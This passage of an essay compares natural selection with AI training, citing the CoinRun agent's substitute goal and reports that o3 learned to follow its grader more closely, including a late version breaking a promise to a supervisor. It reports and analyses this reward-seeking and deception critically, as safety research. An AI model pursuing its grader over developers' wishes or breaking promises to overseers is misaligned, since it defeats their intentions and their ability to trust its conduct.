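These experiments count against the view that animals fail to pursue fitness only because natural selection was too weak. The CoinRun agent had strong, direct training and still acquired a substitute goal, because nothing in its training distinguished the substitute from the reward and it had no information about how it was scored. The o3 model could represent its grader from the start, and further training made it follow the grader more closely. Stronger selection seems to bring an agent closer to pursuing what selection favours, but perhaps only if the agent can represent that target.

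The evidence therefore favours the explanation that animals value food and status because they could not know how their actions affected their number of descendants. It also fits the conjecture of Sorg and colleagues that substitute goals become less useful as agents become less limited. But a small game-playing network and a large language model differ too much for a good controlled comparison, and o3 was becoming more capable as training continued.

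The evidence fits less well with the prediction that more selection would only add and refine narrow mechanisms. As o3's training continued, one general consideration, what the grader rewards, gained influence over choices as different as quotation marks and broken promises. But the effect was uneven across tasks, and Anthropic's results suggest that it can be shallow. Current models may well be kludges that combine some general reward-seeking with many narrower habits.

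Yudkowsky and Soares are right that selecting for something need not produce an agent that wants it, as the CoinRun agent showed. But an AI that wants what training selects for could also be dangerous. Nobody designed natural selection for a purpose, so a human who cared only about fitness would not be thwarting anyone's plans. Developers, however, use reward as an imperfect stand-in for what they want. A model that pursues reward will act against their wishes wherever the two differ, as the late version of o3 did when it broke its promise to a supervisor.
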